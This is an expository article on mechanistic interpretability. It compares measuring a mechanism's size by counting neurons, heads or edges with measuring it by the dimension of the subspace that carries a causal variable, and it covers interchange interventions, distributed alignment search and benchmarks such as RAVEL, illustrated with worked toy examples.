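# Measuring the size of a neural network mechanism by subspace dimension instead of component count

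## Two ways to state how large a mechanism is

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs, in enough detail that a person could write it down. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likened this to turning compiled software back into readable source code. Researchers usually study one behavior at a time, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and look for its mechanism, the part of the network's computation that produces the behavior.

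There are two common ways to measure the size of such a mechanism. One is to count the components (neurons, attention heads or connections) that the behavior needs. The other is to count dimensions, the independent directions in the network's internal activity that carry the quantities the behavior depends on. For the same behavior in the same network, the two numbers can differ by orders of magnitude.

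### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to them. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, which does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

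Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream at one token position to the residual stream at another. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are typically four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

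A component is any part of this machinery that one can count: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, or an edge (the path from one part's output to another's input). The state is the vector of activations at one layer and one token position, on one input.

### Counting components

A circuit is a set of components that accounts for a behavior. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model outputs "Mary". They traced most of this behavior to 26 heads.

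To test such a claim, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the behavior persists. Setting a head's output to zero is crude, because later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, replacing each outside head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Another option is to patch the outside parts, giving them the values they take on one particular other input.

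Faithfulness is the share of the behavior that survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the behavior (for instance, the gap between the logits of two competing answers), N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network has a gap of 4, the fully ablated one a gap of 0 and the circuit a gap of 3, faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 when the omitted parts work against the behavior.

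The component count is the number of components needed to reach a stated faithfulness. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of a model meant as a testbed for interpretability, a median of 12 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and a budget of 50 was enough for 15 of the 16 prompts.

Such a number depends on several choices, the first being which parts can be removed. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running, so their 26 counts only heads, although knocking out all the MLP layers after the first makes the model fail the task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does roughly the reverse, ablating MLP neurons outside the circuit and leaving the attention heads and the early layers untouched.

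The unit matters even more. The five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts MLP neurons. Changing the unit also changed the circuits' properties. With heads and MLP layers as the unit, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did, by 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under another. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied widely between examples. A median of only about 4% of the neurons in a single example's circuit were among those that recurred in at least half of the examples.

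The result also depends on which values replace the outputs of the removed components. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) examined how Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, labels a new sentence after a dozen labelled examples in its prompt. They kept 67 heads they had identified and replaced the output of all others at the final position. When they used averages from ordinary text as replacements, the chosen heads preserved none of the behavior, and a random set of the same size did no worse. Those averages were so far from the heads' usual output that the late layers received a state unlike anything they normally process. When they used values from closely matched prompts, the test distinguished good sets from bad ones, and a slightly larger circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label.

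### Directions and rotation

Two neurons are enough to illustrate the geometry behind counting dimensions. If we plot the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, each state of the pair is a point on the plane. A direction is an arrow from the origin, and the two neuron axes are two of infinitely many directions. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their weighted sums, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in it. A line through the origin has dimension 1, and the whole plane has dimension 2. A rotation turns the axes while the points stay where they are. This gives the points new coordinates but loses no information, because turning the axes back recovers the old ones.

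Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a tiny network to show why this matters. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute, with rounded weights,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. All four answers come out right. Neither neuron holds p, and neither holds q. But the two formulas simply turn the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, so if one turns the axes by the same angle, the first new coordinate is p and the second is q. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the state 0.94 along one neuron and 0.34 along the other, which is two neurons but a single direction.

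There is no reason to prefer the residual stream's original axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would produce a model with identical behavior. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so their axes matter to the computation.

The idea that a network might represent a quantity as a pattern over many units is much older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), contrasted local schemes, which use one unit per entity, with distributed schemes, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. In the same year, Paul Smolensky proposed that such patterns become interpretable along axes that do not line up with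 single units. Geiger and colleagues cite him as the source of their approach.

### Interchange interventions

The claim that a direction "holds p" is causal, so it needs a causal test. The usual test is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of some component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The Colosseum sentence is called the base input, and the Eiffel Tower sentence is called the source input. The inserted activation has an advantage over zeros and averages because the network produces it on a real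 input.

The test becomes more precise when there is a proposed algorithm for the behavior, with named intermediate quantities called causal variables. Mueller and colleagues use two-digit addition, where a natural candidate is the carried 1. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which has none. Running the algorithm on the base with the carry from the source gives 32 instead of 42. So if some part of the network's state holds the carry, replacing only that part with its value from the source should make the network answer 32 as well.

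Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. *PLOT* (2026) gives the current definition, in which the swapped part may be a set of coordinates or a k-dimensional rotated subspace. The subspace dimension k is the second measure of a mechanism's size.

In the two-neuron network, let the causal variable be p, the base input be p = 0, q = 1, and the source input be p = q = 1. With p from the source, the algorithm predicts "true". Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network answers "false". Swapping along the rotated axis for p gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so it answers "true". Over all sixteen pairs of inputs, swapping the first neuron matches the prediction fifteen times, an IIA of 94%, and the rotated swap matches every time. Swapping both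 neurons scores only 75% because it replaces q as well as p. Leaving the state unchanged also scores 75%, so an IIA is hard to interpret without that baseline.

The score has other limits. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that a single average does not show on which inputs the proposed algorithm fails. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that the score compares only final outputs, not the algorithm's inner variables. In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent. The subspace it returns can pass the test and still be misleading about what the network does.

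### One value in a hundred neurons

Suppose a layer takes a number x and sets each of 100 neurons to x/100, and a later part of the network sums the neurons to output x. If x is 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, swapping in one neuron's source value changes that neuron from 0 to 0.01 and moves the output 1% of the way to 1. Swapping ten neurons moves it 10% of the way, and it takes all 100 to bring it to 1. The component count is therefore 100, or 95 if a faithfulness of 0.95 is enough.

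Now swap along the one direction that the neurons share, v = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), an arrow of length 1. The rule in Makelov and colleagues for patching along a single direction is

new state = base state + (p_source − p_base) · v,

where p is the state's coordinate along v. That coordinate is 0.1 for the source and 0 for the base, so the swap adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to every neuron, and the output becomes 1. A single direction carries the whole effect, and the dimension is 1.

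Both swaps give the hundred neurons the same values when the neurons hold only x, but the results can differ when they also hold a second number y. We can add y by raising the first fifty neurons by y/100 and lowering the other fifty by the same amount. The sum of all the neurons is still x, and the sum of the first fifty minus the sum of the rest is y. Swapping all 100 neurons now exchanges both numbers, while swapping along v exchanges only x. A list of the neurons that hold x would be the same as the list for y.

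For neurons at one place in the network, the dimension can never exceed the number of neurons, because if swapping n neurons is enough, so is swapping the n-dimensional subspace that their axes span. The dimension can exceed the number of attention heads, because a single head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions and can carry a variable that needs several.

Gao and Gao found something close to the invented case in a real model. In their labelling task, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at its label. No head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and knocking out six of the identified heads has no more effect than knocking out six random heads from the same layers. Yet the heads' outputs lie along one direction per task, so the variable needs only one dimension.

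The resemblance has limits. In the invented network the neurons are exact copies, so a single one, amplified a hundredfold, could replace them all. Gao and Gao tried the equivalent on a different group of heads in the same circuit, those that later read the labels. They knocked out seventeen of the twenty heads and amplified the remaining three fourfold, but this recovered only about half of the loss on one type of label and much less on the other. The seventeen evidently carry information that the three lack. It is unclear whether the same is true of the heads that write the class.

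A mechanism with a hundred neurons and one dimension is large by component count but small by dimension. The choice of measure matters to anyone who hopes to explain networks completely, whether to find safety problems before they do harm or, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, to get guarantees about how a model will behave. If dimension is the right measure, a full explanation of a large network might be fairly short even though the network's activity is spread over nearly all its components. If component count is the right measure, explaining this one mechanism means covering a hundred separate contributions, along with whatever else those neurons do.

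## Finding the subspace that carries a variable

Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for k directions at one place in the network such that swapping the state along only those directions changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts.

### The procedure

The first step is to write down an algorithm for the task. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Their algorithm has three variables: the input month, the offset (how many months to add) and the output month. It needs only enough detail to give the new answer when one variable changes.

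Several algorithms can fit the same behavior, and interventions help choose between them. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, whether a price lies between two bounds. One candidate algorithm checks the price against each bound. Another checks whether the price's distance from the midpoint of the bounds is within half the distance between them. Both algorithms always give the right answer. At their best sites, the first reached an IIA of 86% and the second 70%. With random rotations, IIA was about 50% for the first and 60% for the second.

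The second step is to build pairs of inputs. Suppose the base prompt is "two months after April" and the source prompt is "six months after October". With the input month taken from the source, the algorithm predicts December, two months after October. The base's own answer is June and the source's is April, so a swap that changes nothing would fail the test, and so would one that copies the source's whole answer. Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs from prompts that the model answers correctly, because the algorithm describes correct answers and the model's mistakes would count against a good subspace.

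A swap that has no effect still passes the test when the base and source inputs share the variable's value, so *PLOT* scores pairs with different values separately from pairs with the same value.

Next comes the site, meaning a layer and a token position. For the input month, a good site is the residual stream at the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18. The base and source states there, h_b and h_s, are vectors of d = 4,096 numbers. DAS learns a matrix P with d rows and k columns, where the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The swap is

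h_new = h_b + P Pᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Read from right to left, the formula takes the difference between the two states, uses Pᵀ to measure that difference along the k directions, and uses P to turn the k measurements back into a change in the full state. The part of the state perpendicular to P's columns keeps its base value. With k = 1, this is the single-direction rule that Makelov and colleagues use. With k = d, P Pᵀ leaves every vector unchanged, so the formula replaces the whole state.

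The rest of the network then runs as usual, and training adjusts P to minimize the cross-entropy

L(P) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log prob_P(yᵢ | bᵢ, sᵢ),

where yᵢ is the answer that the algorithm predicts for pair i and prob_P is the probability that the network assigns to it after the swap. Gradient descent carries the error back through the later layers to P, while the network's own weights stay fixed. IIA itself cannot serve as the objective. It counts successes, so a small turn of P usually leaves it unchanged and gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

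Training can still settle on a poor solution. Geiger and colleagues trained from three random starts and kept the best result. Feucht and colleagues initialized the columns within a subspace that accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the training states.

The last step is to test the subspace on held-out pairs. Using 512 of these, Feucht and colleagues measured an IIA of 93% for the input month and 98% for the offset, each with k = 8. Just after the layer-18 MLP, the IIA for the input month drops by about 80 points, and the output month becomes swappable instead, with an IIA of 85%. This is good evidence that the model combines the two inputs in this MLP.

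How much a held-out test proves depends on what is new in it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of entities such as cities and people, uses one test split with new prompts about familiar entities and another with new entities. Simple classifiers trained on Llama2-7B's states identified a city's country with 100% accuracy on new prompts but 78% on new cities. For longitude, accuracy on new cities was 13%. A method can do well on the first split by memorizing the cities in its training data. In a stricter check of their own result, Wu and colleagues learned the rotation with one price bracket and tested it with another, and the IIA did not fall.

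Even a subspace that passes the test on new pairs may hold information from which the variable can be computed, rather than the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The variable was whether the first word entails the second. A 256-dimensional subspace gave an IIA of 100%. They then froze that rotation and learned a second one inside the subspace. Half of the subspace's dimensions held the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 98%. The network had stored the identities of both words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

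The same check gave a different result for a small network that reads two pairs of objects and reports whether both pairs have the same relation (match or mismatch). The second search scored 51%, about chance, so the subspace for "the first two objects match" contained no usable record of the first object.

### The two-neuron network in full

The two-neuron network introduced at the start is small enough to check by hand. Its weights, 0.94 and 0.34, are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. Its output is O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where −1.8 is the bias, and a positive O means "true".

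| p | q | h₁ | h₂ | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 |

With the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = q = 1, swapping neuron h₁ failed to transfer p, leaving O at −0.26. Turning the resulting state, (0.60, 0.94), back by 20 degrees gives p = 0.88 and q = 0.68. The swap failed because it brought in most of p but also removed about a third of q.

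The rotated swap avoids this. Rotating both states back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating that forward by 20 degrees gives (0.60, 1.28), which matches the "true" row of the table.

A source with p = 1 and q = 0 makes a harder test because the network outputs "false" for both the source and the base. The algorithm takes p from the source and q from the base, so it predicts "true". P is the single column (0.94, 0.34). The source state minus the base state is (1.28, −0.60), and its coordinate along P is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00. Adding 1.00 × P to the base state gives (0.60, 1.28) again. Copying the whole source state would have given "false".

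Swapping along any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees, not just 20, gives the correct result for all sixteen pairs. A perfect IIA therefore narrows the direction to this range but doesn't identify the true direction within it.

### Learning d directions or only k

In its original form, DAS learns a full d-by-d rotation, swaps the first k rotated coordinates and rotates back. For Alpaca, d is 4,096, and Wu and colleagues report that the matrix has 16.8 million parameters.

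Most entries of the full d-by-d matrix have no effect on the swap. The other d − k columns do not appear in the formula, and the k columns enter only through P Pᵀ. Rotating those k columns among themselves leaves this product unchanged, because (PQ)(PQ)ᵀ = P Q Qᵀ Pᵀ = P Pᵀ for any k-by-k rotation Q. So it is enough to learn k vectors. With k = 8 and d = 4,096, that means 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% of the full matrix. Huang et al. and Feucht et al. both do this. With 128 vectors, Huang et al. needed about 50 seconds of training per thousand pairs on one GPU.

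The individual columns therefore have no meaning by themselves, and two training runs can return entirely different vectors that span the same subspace. The full rotation is still useful for learning k together with the directions, as Wu and colleagues did by training a movable boundary along the rotated coordinates.

The size of the rotation matrix also limits how many token positions a single search can cover. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so a full rotation at one position has about 590,000 entries. Joining the states of twenty tokens gives 15,360 dimensions and a matrix of 236 million entries. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched only the token from which BERT makes its classification. Learning only k vectors makes a joint search much more manageable, because the number of entries then grows in proportion to the number of positions.

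Most searches cover one position at a time, which can mislead in two ways. If a variable is spread over several tokens, swapping it at one of them may have little effect, and the IIA will be low even though the variable exists. If the network copies a variable to several positions, the search finds it more than once. In Alpaca, swapping the result of the price check works well around layer 10 at a token shortly after the price, much less well at the next four tokens, and well again at the last token. The k found at one site is the size of the variable at that site, and the variable may also be present at other sites.

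### Finding the site

Whole-state patching is an easy way to start because it requires no training. Feucht and colleagues swapped entire states at each layer and at several positions. For questions about weekdays, the offset reaches the last token at layer 15, where swapping the whole state gives the predicted answer 81% of the time. The answer itself appears at that token around layer 18.

The input day was harder to find because whole-state patching could isolate it only at its own token. By the time it reaches the last token, the offset is already there, so replacing the state replaces both. DAS can separate them, but only when run in the right place. Feucht and colleagues ran it at the last token for each variable, before and after the MLP in all 32 layers, and for every k from 1 to 8, which required about 1,500 training runs for one task.

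*PLOT* replaces most of this search with a matching problem. For each variable, the method uses a fixed set of pairs to record how the algorithm's output changes when the variable takes its source value. For each candidate site, it records how the network's output probabilities change when the state there takes its source value. Both kinds of record have the same format, so one can measure the distance between them.

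Optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, then matches all variables to all sites at once. It spreads a fixed amount of weight per variable over the sites, giving more to sites whose effects resemble the variable's. A relaxed version can leave irrelevant sites with almost no weight. An ordinary interchange test on separate pairs then compares the sites with the most weight, and DAS runs only at the site that scores best.

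*PLOT* tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, answering multiple-choice questions. Running DAS at all 26 layers took 510 minutes and reached an average IIA of 89.6%. Running it only at the layers chosen by matching took 25 minutes and reached 87.5%. In a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, the guided search was 3.6 times faster with no loss of accuracy. The approach should be weakest where two variables share a site, as at Llama's last token, because the first round of matching relies on whole-state swaps.

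### Choosing directions without intervening

DAS takes a lot of compute because every training step runs the network and sends gradients back through it. Several older methods need only a collection of stored states. The two-neuron network shows how these methods can fail.

The simplest method is the difference of class means, which subtracts the average state when p is 0 from the average state when p is 1. If all four inputs are equally common, the result is (0.94, 0.34), which is exactly the right direction. But if the data contain only the inputs where p and q agree, the result points at 65 degrees instead of 20 and mixes the two variables equally, so swapping along it fails.

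Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the states vary most. The network's four states are the corners of a square, and their variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't distinguish 20 degrees from any other angle. In larger networks PCA can rank directions, but it ranks them by variance, not by their relation to any particular variable. Huang and colleagues had to train a classifier afterward to decide which components belonged to which attribute.

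A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the variable from the state. The direction it relies on shows where information about the variable is available, but not whether later layers use that information. Huang and colleagues tested an adversarial version that looks for the k directions whose removal most impairs such a classifier.

A sparse autoencoder represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *RAVEL* uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for a 4,096-dimensional state. One can then identify the features associated with the variable and swap their values. Unlike a rotation, this representation is not perfectly reversible, so the swap also introduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

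None of these methods uses the network's output to choose directions. This was a disadvantage in Huang and colleagues' comparison, where methods trained on interventions did better. Ignoring the output also has a benefit, because a search that rewards any change in the output may choose a direction that steers the network but doesn't carry the variable when the network runs normally.

### Where the neurons' own axes matter

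Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the residual stream does not change what a model computes if one adjusts the matrices around it to match. If a layer computes Wh, one can rotate the stream to Rh and replace W by WRᵀ, and the layer still computes WRᵀRh = Wh. This also works in a model like Llama, which normalizes the vector before each layer. The normalization divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation does not change, and then multiplies each coordinate by a constant that one can absorb into W.

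The same trick fails inside an MLP's hidden layer. Suppose two neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The trick also fails in Llama's MLPs, because each neuron passes one number through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second number belonging to the same neuron.

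DAS can still run in a hidden layer, but the swap has side effects that it would not have in the residual stream. For example, if two ReLU neurons have base activations (0, 2) and source activations (0, 0), swapping along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (−1, 1), and no ReLU neuron can output −1. If the swap happens before the nonlinearity instead, its effect depends on which neurons it pushes past zero, so the same step along a direction can have a large effect on one input and none on another.

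This is a reason to treat a hidden layer's neurons as natural units, and it doesn't apply to the residual stream's coordinates. But a given variable may not line up with individual neurons. On the four-object matching task, Geiger and colleagues found an IIA of up to 100% with DAS's learned rotations, against 60% for the best block of adjacent neurons. Much of that gap seems to come from requiring the neurons to be adjacent. When *PLOT* repeated the task without that requirement in a network of similar size, neurons scored 99.3% and DAS 99.7%. In one run, six neurons were enough for one variable and five for the other.

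In the four-bit adder, by contrast, swapping the state's original coordinates reached an IIA of only 79%, even though that state also passes through functions that act on each coordinate separately. Swapping along PCA directions reached 94%, and DAS reached 99%.

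## Choosing the number of dimensions and reading it

DAS finds the best subspace of a given dimension k, but the experimenter has to choose k. A successful swap shows only that k is large enough, because swapping all d dimensions at a site would also transfer the variable, along with everything else the site holds. To rule out a k that is too large, the experimenter also has to check that the swap doesn't change other variables.

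Suppose the two-neuron network had eight extra neurons that its output ignored, giving its state ten dimensions. A swap would match the algorithm on every pair of inputs as long as the subspace contained p's direction and was perpendicular to q's. Such a subspace can have any dimension from 1 to 9, so a search that returned k = 9 would score as well as one that returned k = 1. With all ten dimensions, the swap would also replace q, and the IIA would fall to 75%. The size of the variable is the smallest k at which the swap reaches a stated accuracy, just as a component count is the smallest number of parts that reaches a stated faithfulness.

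### Transfer and isolation

Huang and colleagues built both requirements into *RAVEL*. For example, to test a subspace of Llama2-7B's state that should hold a city's continent, the experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the subspace's value with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". This should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap during "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The cause score is the share of swaps that give the target attribute the value for the source entity (here, Tokyo). The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave another attribute at the value for the base entity (here, Paris), averaged over all the other attributes.

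*RAVEL* ranks methods by the average of the two scores. A swap that changes nothing averages about 50%, because its cause score is near 0% and its isolation score is near 100%. For the sizes of physical objects, the sparse autoencoder's features came close to this, with 3% for cause and 95% for isolation. Replacing the whole state averaged only 40.5% on new entities, which is lower than the average for a swap that changes nothing. That 40.5% also implies a cause score of at most 81%, so even a whole-state swap at one token often failed to transfer the attribute. Some of the information presumably reaches the answer by another route.

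When Huang and colleagues increased the subspace from about 1% of the dimensions to about half of them, cause scores generally rose and isolation scores fell. The balance between the two scores also depends on the objective used to find the subspace. Ordinary DAS, which optimizes only for transfer, found a subspace for a city's country that scored 84% for cause and 30% for isolation on new cities. A multi-task version, which also penalizes changes to other attributes, scored 66% and 83% at the same site.

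The multi-task version achieved high averages with roughly 160 of the 4,096 dimensions, about 4%. But Huang and colleagues tried k = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, and for most attributes 512 or 2,048 gave the best average. The number of dimensions chosen therefore depends heavily on whether one wants the best score or a score close to it. Each value they tried is four times the one before, so the search locates the best k only roughly.

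Sometimes no k satisfies both requirements. All five methods that used labelled data had trouble separating latitude from longitude and country from language. Isolation also varied by layer, rising for the country subspace from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16, so a subspace that disturbs other attributes in one layer may be acceptable in a later one.

### Small networks and BERT

Geiger and colleagues varied k in their object-matching task (hierarchical equality) and their BERT experiment. In the matching task, the algorithm has two yes-or-no variables, one for each pair of objects. In the BERT experiment, the variables are the entailment relation and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer.

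| Network and site | Dimensions per variable | Share of the state per variable | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, 16 neurons, layer 1 | 1 | 6% | 88% |
| | 2 | 13% | 97% |
| | 8 | 50% | 100% |
| Equality, 32 neurons, layer 1 | 2 | 6% | 93% |
| | 4 | 13% | 97% |
| | 16 | 50% | 99% |
| BERT, 768 dimensions, layer 9 | 64 | 8% | 96% |
| | 128 | 17% | 99% |
| | 256 | 33% | 100% |

Geiger and colleagues use "intervention size" to mean the number of dimensions for each variable. At size 256 in BERT, one set of 256 dimensions holds the entailment relation and another 256 hold negation. Half the intervention size, which their captions also mention, is the size of the smaller subspace they later looked for inside the first. In the 16-neuron network, size 8 therefore gives each of the two variables eight dimensions, which uses all sixteen. The perfect score shows that the layer splits cleanly into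 two halves, but it gives little information about how much of its half each variable needs.

One dimension per variable already gives 88%, compared with 60% for the best block of adjacent neurons. Geiger and colleagues also took the best learned rotation and matched each of its directions to the neuron with the largest weight, which gave 73%. This suggests that a few dimensions are enough, but that they do not correspond to a few individual neurons.

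The narrower equality network needs two dimensions per variable to reach 97%, and the other, which is twice as wide, needs four, so both use the same share of the layer. If a yes-or-no variable had a fixed size, doubling the width should not have changed the number of dimensions it needs. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison is a reason to report d alongside k.

Every figure in the table is the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. This hardly matters for the small networks, where 640,000 pairs constrained a rotation matrix with 256 entries in the narrower network and 1,024 in the wider. In BERT, only 24,000 pairs constrained a far larger matrix, so overfitting is a much greater risk.

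The BERT experiment also doesn't show how few dimensions the entailment variable needs. When Geiger and colleagues searched for that variable alone, IIA was 100% at all three sizes, so the smallest size they tried may still be far too large. Their second search showed that the entailment subspace split into parts that encode the identities of the two words. 32 of the subspace's 64 dimensions were enough to transfer one word's identity with an IIA of 97%. The dimension count for "entailment" is therefore a count for two word identities, each of which has many more possible values than yes and no.

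### Learning the boundary

Finding the smallest sufficient k with ordinary DAS requires training a new subspace for every candidate value. A run on Alpaca took Wu and colleagues about an hour and a half, so trying all 4,096 values at a single site would take one GPU about 256 days. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns k together with the rotation.

Gradient descent can't adjust k directly because k is a whole number. Boundless DAS makes the cut-off gradual instead. After the rotation, each variable has a block of neighboring coordinates that starts at a boundary a and ends at a boundary b. Coordinate i receives the weight

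mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how gradual the edges are. The new value of the coordinate is (1 − mᵢ) times its base value plus mᵢ times its source value.

Suppose a = 0 and b = 300. At β = 50, coordinate 250 takes about 73% of its value from the source, and coordinate 350 takes about 27%. Moving b slightly changes both weights, so the loss has a slope with respect to b. Training gradually lowers (anneals) β from 50 to 0.1. By the end, coordinate 299 comes entirely from the source and coordinate 301 entirely from the base. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, and k is the width of the block.

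Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca's price task, using the algorithm that checks the price against each bound. The algorithm has two yes-or-no variables, which they required to have equal widths. In a sample of 100 runs, some blocks shrank to nothing, which they took to mean that the site held no useful subspace. In the successful runs, each variable kept 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, and IIA stayed stable while the blocks shrank to that size. Random rotations left IIA near 50% even with the learned widths, so a few hundred arbitrary dimensions would not have worked.

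### Why a yes-or-no variable takes hundreds of dimensions

In principle, one dimension is enough for a variable with two values. If the states for "yes" and "no" differ by the same vector on every input, swapping the component along that vector transfers the variable.

Alpaca may need more dimensions because its subspaces encode more than a yes or no. BERT's did, and a second search inside Alpaca's subspaces could show whether they also split into simpler quantities. The direction from "no" to "yes" may also vary somewhat with the price or phrasing, in which case a subspace that works for all of them would have to contain all those directions.

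Other dimensions may remain only because training didn't remove them. Wu and colleagues minimize the same cross-entropy as in ordinary DAS, with no penalty for width. Once the remaining extra coordinates neither help nor harm, the gradient that would move the boundary further in is almost zero, as with the eight ignored neurons in the example above. Training also lasted only about 940 steps, so some boundaries might have kept moving with longer training.

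Adding a penalty for width would remove some of this slack, but k would then depend on the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues used such a penalty in a related method that selects individual neurons instead of directions, and they controlled the number of selected neurons by changing the penalty's weight. When they also trained the method to leave other attributes alone, it generally worked better with no penalty, because this training already discouraged selecting unnecessary neurons.

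Retraining with smaller and smaller k until accuracy drops is a more direct way to find how many dimensions are needed. Results at small k suggest that many of Alpaca's 200 to 400 dimensions are unnecessary. One dimension per variable gave 88% accuracy in the 16-neuron equality network, eight were enough for months and offsets in Llama-3.1-8B, and in GPT-2 small a single direction can carry the signal for which of two names came first. These are different tasks and models, so they don't settle the number for Alpaca, but its learned width is better read as an upper limit on the size of a yes-or-no variable than as the size itself.

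### Learned and swept dimensions in 2026

The largest recent sweep comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They showed models a few descriptions paired with words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", then asked for the word matching a new description. They looked for directions along which the model arranges the concepts the same way from the middle layers to the late ones, and did not use DAS.

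Xu and colleagues chose the number of dimensions with a shuffling test. In each layer, they randomly reassigned the states to different concepts 500 times, which destroys any real agreement between layers. They kept only the directions whose agreement in the real data exceeded 95% of the shuffled results. In Llama-3.1 70B, this left 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions. To test the subspace, they scrambled part of the prompt, then restored the state from the intact prompt along those dimensions only. This recovered up to 91% of the lost performance when the example descriptions were wrong and up to 98% when the new description was wrong.

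They then repeated the tests with 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. Restoring more dimensions always recovered more performance, even from 1,180 to 2,048, so this test gave no natural stopping point. When they instead deleted everything outside the subspace, performance was already close to normal in most layers at about 1,180 dimensions, and 2,048 added little. The arrangement of concepts also agreed much less between layers and between sets of examples at 2,048. Even with one model and one task, the right dimension depends on the intervention and on the other requirements the subspace has to meet.

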